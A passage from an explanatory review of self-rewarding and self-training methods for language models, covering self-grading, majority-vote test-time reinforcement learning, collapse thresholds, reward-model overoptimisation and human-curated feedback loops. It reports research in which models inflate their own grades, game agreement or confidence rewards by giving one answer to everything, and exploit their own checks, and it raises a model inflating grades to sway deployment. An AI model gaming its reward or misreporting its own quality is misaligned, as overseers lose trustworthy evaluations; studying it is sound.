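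These findings apply less directly to self-rewarding than they might seem to. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the same model wrote both answers in every pair, so a general bias toward its own text would raise both scores and cancel out. A failure to detect its own mistakes could still change which answer scores higher. Suppose a model often confuses two drugs, and only one of its two answers contains the confusion. If the model misses the mistake when grading, it may reward the wrong answer for being better written, and training will make the confusion more common.

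### When the grade is the reward

Yuan and colleagues' loop uses only the order of the grades, and it trains the model on the answers. A design that uses the model's own grade as its reward is more vulnerable, because the model can maximize its reward by always giving itself full marks. If grades run from 0 to 1 and honest grades average r, a model that always gives itself 1 gets 1 − r more reward per answer on average, however bad its answers are. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats repeatedly stimulated their own brains through electrodes instead of seeking food.

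Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether training finds this strategy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news in one sentence. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
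|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade was not used in training. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation was close to zero or negative when the grade was not used in training. Using the grade as the reward raised inflation on film reviews to about 0.20.

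The summaries also got worse. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the selfgrade condition while its outside score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right, so grade inflation does not always prevent a model from learning the task.

For the summaries, the outside score was ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. Even a good summary may score far below 1, so part of the 0.55 may reflect the scale rather than overconfidence. The difference between the two conditions, 0.37, better estimates the effect of control over the reward.

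Meta-Rewarding falls between this design and that of Yuan and colleagues. It never rewarded the model for giving high grades, but it trained the model on its own judgements, and the grades still rose. Separating the grade from the reward removes the direct incentive for inflation but doesn't rule out other causes. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a reward if it could tell that people would use them to decide whether to deploy it. Neither of their models did this, but both were small.

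### Tying the judge to checkable tasks

Some recent systems combine a model's own verdicts with an outside standard. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI used explicit criteria for success and tool use both in making training data for its open-weight model Kimi K2 and in reinforcement learning. The survey also describes SSR-Zero, a translation system in which one model alternates between translating and judging. Translation rarely has a single correct answer, so a program can check less of it.

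One approach adds the model's verdict to a checked result. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to reason about sound recordings. The model writes several lines of reasoning, and a copy of it compares them in pairs, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. A line that wins two of its three comparisons and ties the third scores 2.5/3, or 0.83. The total reward is

R = (outcome reward) + α × (self-critique score).

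If the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any α below 1 keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. But when all the answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, only the model's own verdicts separate them. The outcome check does not correct those verdicts, just as natural selection on the tail in Lande's model does not correct the preference for it, so the judge's preferences about reasoning can still drift in these cases.

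A model can also write the criteria. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model lists the requirements for a good answer and then writes the answer. Training rewards the answer for meeting both the model's list and a reference list that the model can't change. Without the reference list, the model could set trivial requirements, such as "the answer is in English", and meet them all, a risk the paper acknowledges. The reference list improves the model's own list only indirectly, because it is used to score only the answer.

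*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) applies the anchor to the model's verdict on its own answer. The model criticises each step of its reasoning, then marks its answer right or wrong. It earns a separate reward when that mark matches the answer key, so it loses that reward if it marks a wrong answer right. In Lande's terms, this is a cost on the preference. The cost applies directly only to the final verdict, because the training data contains no correct critiques of individual steps. The method also requires an answer key, and the tasks where people most want a model to judge itself, such as essays and advice, don't have one. Training a judge on mathematics helps with those tasks only if the skill carries over, which would have to be tested against human judgements.

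## Agreement and confidence as rewards

A model can also grade its own work without writing a verdict. Training can reward it for matching its most common answer, as R-Zero does, or for its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its output. Neither method needs a known correct answer or a judge. Both rely on the assumption that the model tends to be right when it is consistent or confident, but training on these rewards can make that assumption false.

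### Letting the model vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the very questions that it will face in a test, without the answers. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
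4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more probable.

When the question comes up again, the updated model holds a new vote, so the pseudo-label can change.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. On MATH-500, which is easier, its accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B gained much less on AIME, rising from 4.6 to 10.0 per cent, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 to 0. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

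The trained models could be more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. That vote is the usual ceiling for self-training, since a model that copies the vote's answers perfectly can only be as accurate as they are. Zuo and colleagues attribute the extra gain to repeating the vote during training, so that the pseudo-labels improve as the model does.

Test scores can rise even when the votes are wrong. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was almost always wrong. After the first 100 steps, the vote never matched the correct answer, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems. They think that extra confidence still helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right. They also cite earlier work that attributes the first gains to learning the expected answer format. Ding (2026), in *Collective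 Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, notes that even random rewards can improve some models.

The vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote reduces dozens of responses to a single label. A 33-to-31 split therefore produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

### Sharpening

The formula for the best policy under a fixed reward shows what the vote does to a model. Let p be the total probability of the responses that end in the most common answer. They all earn 1, so the formula multiplies their probability by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Other responses earn 0 and keep the probability they had. Dividing by the new total gives

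p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a 60 per cent majority grows to about 80 per cent in one round and 92 per cent in two. The same happens if the majority answer is wrong, in which case at most 8 per cent of the model's responses can be right after two rounds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, in which a popular false answer gains votes each round unless an outside tool overturns it.

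The example assumes that each round reaches its optimum and uses the previous round's model as its reference. If the original model remained the reference, the best policy would stay at 80 per cent as long as the vote had the same result.

Confidence rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability q(y) that the model gives to its response y, the best policy is proportional to q(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, each round squares the odds, so a split of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4.

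Each step of real training moves the model only slightly towards the optimum. To test whether the steps add up, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems and drew 1,024 responses at every step. On four problems, the most common answer began with only 7 to 15 per cent of the vote. (A "majority" in this work only needs more votes than any other answer.) Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached at least 98.5 per cent by step 50.

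He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### From agreement to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when the voting continues longer. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses the same reward as TTRL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems and tested it on problems outside those sets.

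On two of the collections, SRT's best results matched those of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, SRT kept pace with that method at first, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 per cent of the method's final performance. After that, its accuracy fell while its reward jumped. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

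A model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum reward, because its answers always agree. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001, which makes e^(1/β) a number with more than 400 digits.

This is a clear case of criterion drift. Early in training, the correct answer to many of these questions would have won the vote, but later it lost because the model had started giving the same answer to every question. When Shafayat and colleagues took the pseudo-labels from the starting model and never updated them, training remained stable and reached about the same performance as SRT at its best. Updating the votes during training, which Zuo and colleagues credit for part of TTRL's success, therefore helped little here and made training less stable.

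Sharpening alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. The sharpening theorem of He et al. assumes that the model's most likely answer to each question never changes. Accuracy would then converge to that of the starting model's majority vote. In mathematics, a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so accuracy should rise and then level off. For the model to end up giving the same answer to every question, its most likely answer has to change on most of them.

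He et al. found a rise and fall with all five rewards they tested on DAPO, even after tuning each one separately. Four of the rewards measure the model's confidence in each token, the word or piece of a word it writes at each step.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from equal | Slow decline |
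| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetition |

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 50-token response scores 0.005, so the model learns to write shorter responses. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the penalty for length, but a model can then raise its reward by repeating predictable text.

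He and colleagues then combined the settings that had done most to stabilise training. The model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. They conclude that the rewards cause the collapse and that better engineering would only delay it. This run used one small model, so it is weaker evidence about when, or whether, a much larger one would fail.

### How long different models last

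Some models collapse much sooner than others, and He and colleagues use this difference as a test. They define the Model Collapse Step as the point at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those a correct answer key would give. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models reached that point in 14 to 195 steps.

The models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. A developer choosing among several models could therefore run each one until it collapses and keep the one that lasts longest. For the seven models, this took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all with correct answers.

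He et al. say the test needs no correct answers. But reward accuracy, as they define it, compares each reward with the true one, so somebody has to supply answers for the problems in the test run. Seven models are also a small sample for judging a correlation.

### Why more problems can be worse

More training data usually helps a model, but it can do harm when the reward is agreement or confidence. He et al. trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Every run had the same number of updates, so extra training can't explain the difference.

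Shafayat et al. suggest that a model can run out of things to learn from a small set of problems. Once every attempt at a question produces the same answer, all the attempts earn the same reward, and the question provides no further training signal. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, and giving one answer to everything becomes the easiest way to agree. He et al. add that the model moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512, as measured by KL divergence. Neither explanation predicts the size at which a set becomes too large.

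Ding derives a threshold from a simplified model. Each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −, and the model answers + with probability p. Ding tracks z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even split and positive when + is ahead. The model answers three times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. On average, this moves z in proportion to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

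The factor p(1 − p) comes from the training rule, which makes smaller changes as the model becomes more certain. The factor 2p − 1 comes from the vote. A + answer wins unless both other answers are −, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)². A − answer's chance is 1 − p². The difference is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1.

F is zero at p = 0.5, where neither answer has an advantage. It is 0.048 at p = 0.6, peaks at 0.096 when p is about 0.79, and shrinks as p approaches 1. When p is below 0.5, F is negative and pushes the question towards −.

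In a real network, training on one question also changes the answers to others. Ding represents this with

z = u + λv,

where each question has its own u and all questions share the same v. The shared part stands for anything that moves every answer in the same direction, such as a liking for a particular number, and λ is its strength.

Suppose half the questions are at p = 0.6 and half at p = 0.4. Their drifts are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so there is no net push on v. If chance then raises every p by 0.02, the drifts become 0.057 and −0.039, and the net push moves v further towards +. This raises every p again, which strengthens the push.

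When the model is confident, the drift resists a chance shift instead of amplifying it. If the two groups start at 0.9 and 0.1 and chance raises both by 0.01, their drifts become 0.067 and −0.076, and the remainder pushes v back towards −. The change from amplifying to resisting comes at the peak of F, where the model gives its most likely answers a probability of about 79 per cent.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the answer to each question becomes confident before the shared push can overturn it. Confidence takes longer to build when there are more questions, because the u for any one question gets only 1/N of the training. All the questions contribute to v, so its push grows at the same speed whatever N is, and adding questions gives it more time to grow.

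If the questions start at z = a or z = −a, the shared push multiplies by

(F* / F(a))^(λ²N)

before they reach the 79 per cent mark, where F* is the peak value, 0.096. In Ding's simulations, the chance of collapse passed one half when this factor was about e^2.6, or roughly 13. Setting the two equal gives the critical number of problems:

N_c = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F* / F(a))).

With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the model starts out giving each favourite answer a probability of 62 per cent. F(a) is 0.0576, the logarithm is 0.514, and N_c is about 510; in Ding's simulations it is about 536. According to the formula, the push less than doubles with 128 questions, grows 14-fold with 512 and would grow more than 30,000-fold with 2,048.

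The match between 510 and 536 isn't an independent test, because Ding fitted the constant 2.6 to simulations that included this case. Better evidence is that the constant stayed between 2.1 and 3.6 across settings where the critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740. The similarity to He and colleagues' figure of 512 means little, since Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations and did not measure it in a language model.

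The theory also predicts that a model won't collapse if it starts above the 79 per cent mark on every question. In simulations of such models with up to 16,384 questions, no answers flipped. This fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained only on the third of DAPO where the model's votes were most lopsided. Three passes through those problems led to no reward hacking, and the model performed comparably to one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. That third contains about 5,800 problems, so a small problem set doesn't explain the stability.

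### A test on small networks

Ding then tested the theory on small neural networks. Each network reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Ding first trained the networks briefly with correct answers, which brought them to between 82 and 92 per cent accuracy, and then replaced those answers with majority votes.

One design removes the shared direction by running the network on the digits, running it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracting one result from the other. Anything that raises both equally cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared term back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that, in these networks, collapse onto a single answer requires something that moves all the answers together.

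Whether an ordinary network collapsed depended on the number of questions, in the same way as for He and colleagues' language model. In one version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six collapsed at every size from 512 questions upwards.

Ding had less success in predicting which runs would collapse. The predictions used measurements of each network before majority voting began, including how much a training step on one question changed the answers to others. They matched the more common outcome in 71 per cent of 154 combinations of settings and training-set size, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. The measurements were fairly good for ranking runs by risk. When a run that collapsed was compared with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk 87 per cent of the time.

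Nearly all of the theory's errors underestimated the risk of collapse. For one confident network, it predicted almost no growth in the shared push, but 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed. Some networks were initially protected by a second kind of coupling, in which gaining confidence on one question also raises confidence in the existing answers to others, but training quickly weakened it. That weakening doesn't explain the collapses in the confident network, whose couplings changed little.

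A direct remedy also failed. Ding added a bonus for balancing + and − across each batch. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed, compared with 7 of 8 without it. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums. A check that measured only whether the answers were varied would have missed this.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it remains unknown how well the threshold applies to one. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still described the field as lacking a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

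### What a convergence proof guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated self-rewarding converges, which may seem to contradict these collapses. In the system it analyses, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. Each round trains the next model on the differences in reward between the responses in n pairs, using a method related to DPO.

The theorem concerns each model's own most likely response to a question. It limits the share of questions on which the final model gives that response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit after T rounds is

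(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

The model's doubts about its favourite responses enter through three quantities:

- c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite response, on any question and in any round.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up.
- κ₀ is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite. A model that gives its favourites probabilities of 1/2 and 1/10 on two questions has κ₀ = (2 + 10)/2 = 6.

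The proof requires c and γ to stay above zero and assumes that the class of models under training contains the ideal solution to each round's objective.

The bound shrinks as n grows, so with enough data the model becomes nearly certain of its preferred responses. But the theorem doesn't refer to the correct response, so a model that was certain of a wrong answer to every question would satisfy it perfectly, as would one that gave the same answer to everything. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". It describes the later rounds as efficient learning, but even there the theorem shows only a decrease in the model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with its error.

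The paper also claims that repetition can overcome a poor starting model, because the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with T. But the definitions limit this effect. Since c covers the starting model too, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term in the brackets can't be larger than the first. Any number of extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, ignoring the factors it leaves out.

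The theorem is compatible with the experiments by He and colleagues. Both show that a model becomes more confident in what it already preferred. The experiments also show that this preference can be wrong or can change during training.

### Rewards for confident mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines which errors in the reward do the most damage. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one, and one gives another wrong answer. A majority vote rewards the six but not the three correct ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

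Two of the three measures of bias are reward noise and self-feedback bias. Reward noise is the average difference between the rewards in use and the correct ones, which is 0.9 in this example. Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average difference between the rewards in use and those that the model's own answers would produce. With a plain majority vote there is no such difference, so self-feedback bias is always 1.

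Symmetry bias shows which kind of error dominates. Suppose that half of 100 answers are right, and that a system rewards 20 of the wrong ones and fails to reward 5 of the right ones. The ratio of missed to undeserved rewards is 5/20, or 0.25. If errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 50/50, or 1. The symmetry bias is the difference, −0.75, and a negative value means that the system is more likely to reward a wrong answer than to miss a right one.

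To separate the effects of the three biases, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and corrupted the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it taught the model mistakes rather than just weakening useful lessons. Self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and did damage when it was wrong.

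Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), uses more than one model, normally two:

1. Each model answers every question eight times, and the system pools the answers.
2. An answer's reward is a blend of the pooled vote and the answer's share of the pool. The more confident the models are in the winner, the more the vote counts.
3. When they are less confident, the system trains on fewer of the winning responses.
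4. Each model trains on a different part of the question set, which helps to keep the models different.
5. At the end, the system merges their weights into a single model.

For instance, if the winning answer makes up 60 per cent of the pool and the vote has a weight of 0.6, its reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. An answer that makes up 30 per cent of the pool gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so it still receives some credit if it is the right one.

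Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average score for single attempts and the average chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Training | Single attempt | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier label-free method tested | 35.3 | 51.2 |
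| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

On single attempts, RLER recovered most of the benefit of having correct answers. In the last column, however, every label-free method scored below the untrained model, although RLER reduced the loss. Sharpening would produce this pattern, since a model that concentrates on its most common answer also stops producing alternatives, some of which were right.

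Pooling helps less with mistakes that the models share, and both of RLER's models were versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the pooled vote was wrong, the rewards RLER used for training still had an average error of about 0.5, compared with 0.66 when it used every response.

### Checking an answer instead of repeating it

He and colleagues also tested a reward based on the model's judgment of its own solution, which doesn't depend directly on how often or how confidently the model gives an answer. They used the number puzzle Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, one solution is 3 × 7 + 8. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. The model wrote a solution, answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and earned a reward if it answered yes.

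Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Both solved more new puzzles with this reward than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began to exploit its own checking. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the true success rate kept rising.

The result depended on how well the model could check. The base 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two checking prompts. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

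He and colleagues class this as an external reward because checking is much easier than solving. But the model being trained is also the checker, so each update can change the standard along with the solutions. The model's recovery after step 200 is encouraging for arithmetic, where it can easily work out that a wrong "yes" is wrong. In a task where checking is nearly as hard as solving, the model might not recover. For Countdown, a few lines of code could check the answers, as Python does in Absolute Zero.

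## What keeps a loop tied to human intent

Most tasks can't be checked by a program the way Countdown solutions can. A frozen criterion can't drift, but the system can learn to exploit its mistakes during training. Updating the criterion can correct those mistakes, but it can also cause drift if the updates depend on the system's own outputs.

### Exploiting a frozen criterion

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how exploitation grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller proxy reward models to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher, then optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell, while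 the proxy score kept rising.

One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score followed

R = d(u − v·d),

where u and v depend on the proxy. With invented values of u = 1 and v = 0.2, the score peaks at d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

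Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average are then really 1 point better than average, on average, and those it scores 4 points above are 2 points better. Stronger selection would waste effort but never do harm. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

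A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

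Drift also appears when the criterion is a written list of requirements. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate, harder test until about step 240, when its score peaked at 31.2 per cent. After that, the test score fell while the training measure climbed to 72 per cent. The paper proposes hiding a random selection of the requirements at each step, so that the criterion keeps changing in ways the model's outputs can't influence. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that this leaves the faults in the list unrepaired, and proposes fixing them before training.

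More human labels would make the proxy more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K. This limit grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the best gains closely, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. A KL budget that grows faster than log M risks over-optimisation.

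### Updating the criterion

The obvious response is to retrain the reward model on the answers it scored too highly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a larger model in place of people. In each round, the current language model wrote new answers, the larger model compared them, and a new proxy reward model was trained on the comparisons.

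Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but some remained after the fourth, and most versions gained little after the third. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was reliable but limited how much the model could improve. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

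Gao, Schulman and Hilton had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. In their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds v·d·log k to the final score, so going from four rounds to eight adds the same amount as going from one to two.

Wolf and colleagues' source of truth never changed, so every update pulled the proxy towards the same standard. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how updating can go wrong. Standard training accounts for the reward an answer earns now, but not for how the answer affects the next reward model. The language model can then settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the error. For example, if nearly every new answer sounds confident, the reward model has few comparisons from which to learn that confidence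 and quality are different.

Their remedy penalises the language model for steering future reward models. It prevented this collapse in controlled environments and in training with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This is encouraging, but current systems are much larger.

### How strong an anchor has to be

A simple model shows what an anchor has to overcome. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let e(t) be the criterion's error in round t, such as the number of points by which a judge overrates long answers. Then

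e(t+1) = (1 − α)·ρ·e(t) + b + noise.

Here α is the anchor's weight, between 0 and 1, and b is the bias each round adds. The self-reinforcement, ρ, is the factor by which the loop multiplies an existing error before the anchor corrects it. The table leaves out the noise and starts with zero error.

| ρ | α | Error after 100 rounds | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100b | Grows without limit |
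| 1 | 0.1 | 10b | 10b |
| 1.05 | 0 | 2,610b | Grows without limit |
| 1.05 | 0.04 | 152b | Grows without limit |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 89b | 400b |
| 1.05 | 0.1 | 18b | 18b |

If b is a hundredth of a point and ρ is 1, the judge without an anchor overrates long answers by one point after 100 rounds. An anchor with a weight of 0.1 holds the error at a tenth of a point.

When ρ is 1.05, the error stays bounded only if (1 − α) × 1.05 is less than 1, which requires α to exceed about 0.048. The error runs away if α is just below that value and settles if α is just above it, but after 100 rounds the two errors are similar in size, so an engineer watching the system might not be able to tell which kind it was. A real correction can be too weak to prevent a runaway, as a fitness penalty for choosiness can be in Lande's model.

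In this model, the anchor is always right. If it has an error c, the equation gains a term αc, and with ρ = 1 the loop settles at c + b/α. More weight on the anchor reduces b/α but doesn't change c. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example of such an error, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the labels didn't match what the labellers wanted.

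### Mixing real data into self-training

The best-understood anchor is a store of real examples. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) studies models that train in each round on all the original data plus λ synthetic examples for every real one. Like the results on model collapse, its results concern the generator rather than an evaluation criterion, but here too a fixed source has to keep a changing one from drifting.

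Their proof assumes that training starts close to the best model the design allows, and that the likelihood is smooth with a clear peak there. With unlimited samples, the model returns to that peak if

λ(1 + q) < ½,

where q is larger when even the best model fits the real data poorly. For a perfect fit, q is zero and the condition allows up to one synthetic example for every two real ones. With limited samples, the model stays near the peak with high probability.

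This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In the experiments, one image generator stayed stable on small photographs with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, but on faces it needed more than two real images for every synthetic one. Every model that trained only on its own images got worse. The real images were the same in every round, so stability did not require new ones.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) later extended the proof to any ratio of synthetic to real data, as long as the model can fit the real data well enough. With a perfect fit, each round multiplies the distance from the best model by λ/(1 + λ), the synthetic share of the data. This is the simple model above with ρ = 1 and α equal to the share of real data.

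### When people choose which outputs to keep

Ferbach and colleagues mainly studied loops in which people select the outputs. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user several pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets that developers may use to train later models. The paper assumes that a user picks each of K pictures with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the picture's reward, and that the next model learns the distribution of chosen pictures exactly.

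When K is very large, each round multiplies each picture's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, which weakens each round. People's choices therefore train the model on their preferences even if nobody builds a reward model.

Without real data, the average reward climbs to the highest level that the starting model could reach, and all variation in reward disappears. When each round also includes λ curated pictures for every real one, the average reward still rises above that of the real data. The KL divergence from the real data can't exceed

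−log(1 − λ(K − 1)),

provided that λ is below 1/(K − 1). With four pictures to choose from, the guarantee requires more than three real pictures for each curated one. At one curated picture for every five real ones, the limit on the divergence is about 0.92.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, planes came to dominate within ten rounds. A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, which isn't designed to favour any class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing in two real pictures for every curated one kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still improved.

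The loop amplifies the preferences of whoever does the choosing. Ferbach and colleagues cite a dataset of rated images whose raters, according to its documentation, came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They think users who choose Midjourney pictures probably have a similar bias.

The theorem also gives everyone a single reward function, which hides what happens to minorities. Suppose 60 per cent of users always prefer photographs to drawings and 40 per cent always prefer drawings. Each user picks from two random pictures. If photographs make up a share p of the outputs, their share in the next round is

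p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

Starting from an even split, photographs reach 55 per cent after one round and 89 per cent after ten, and eventually approach 100 per cent, even though the users' tastes never change and every choice is sincere.

A model's outputs may change its users' tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the users' preference move slightly towards the model's average output each round. Without real data, any kind of picture that starts with a large enough lead in both the outputs and the preference takes over. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, when users initially preferred planes, over 95 per cent of the outputs were planes after 20 rounds. The same model moved towards cats when users initially preferred those.

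Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts. Their condition for "enough" is extremely cautious, allowing less than one synthetic picture in ten billion at the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose. In practice, the proportions stayed close to equal when 10 per cent of the pictures were synthetic. The theorem therefore shows that a safe amount of real data exists, but it is little help in choosing that amount.

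Real data also costs money, especially for rare classes. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four expensive classes above 8 per cent of the outputs. An equal mix of all ten classes met this goal for 65,600 units per round. A mix designed to favour the four expensive classes met it for 44,043 units, with two-thirds of the training set synthetic.

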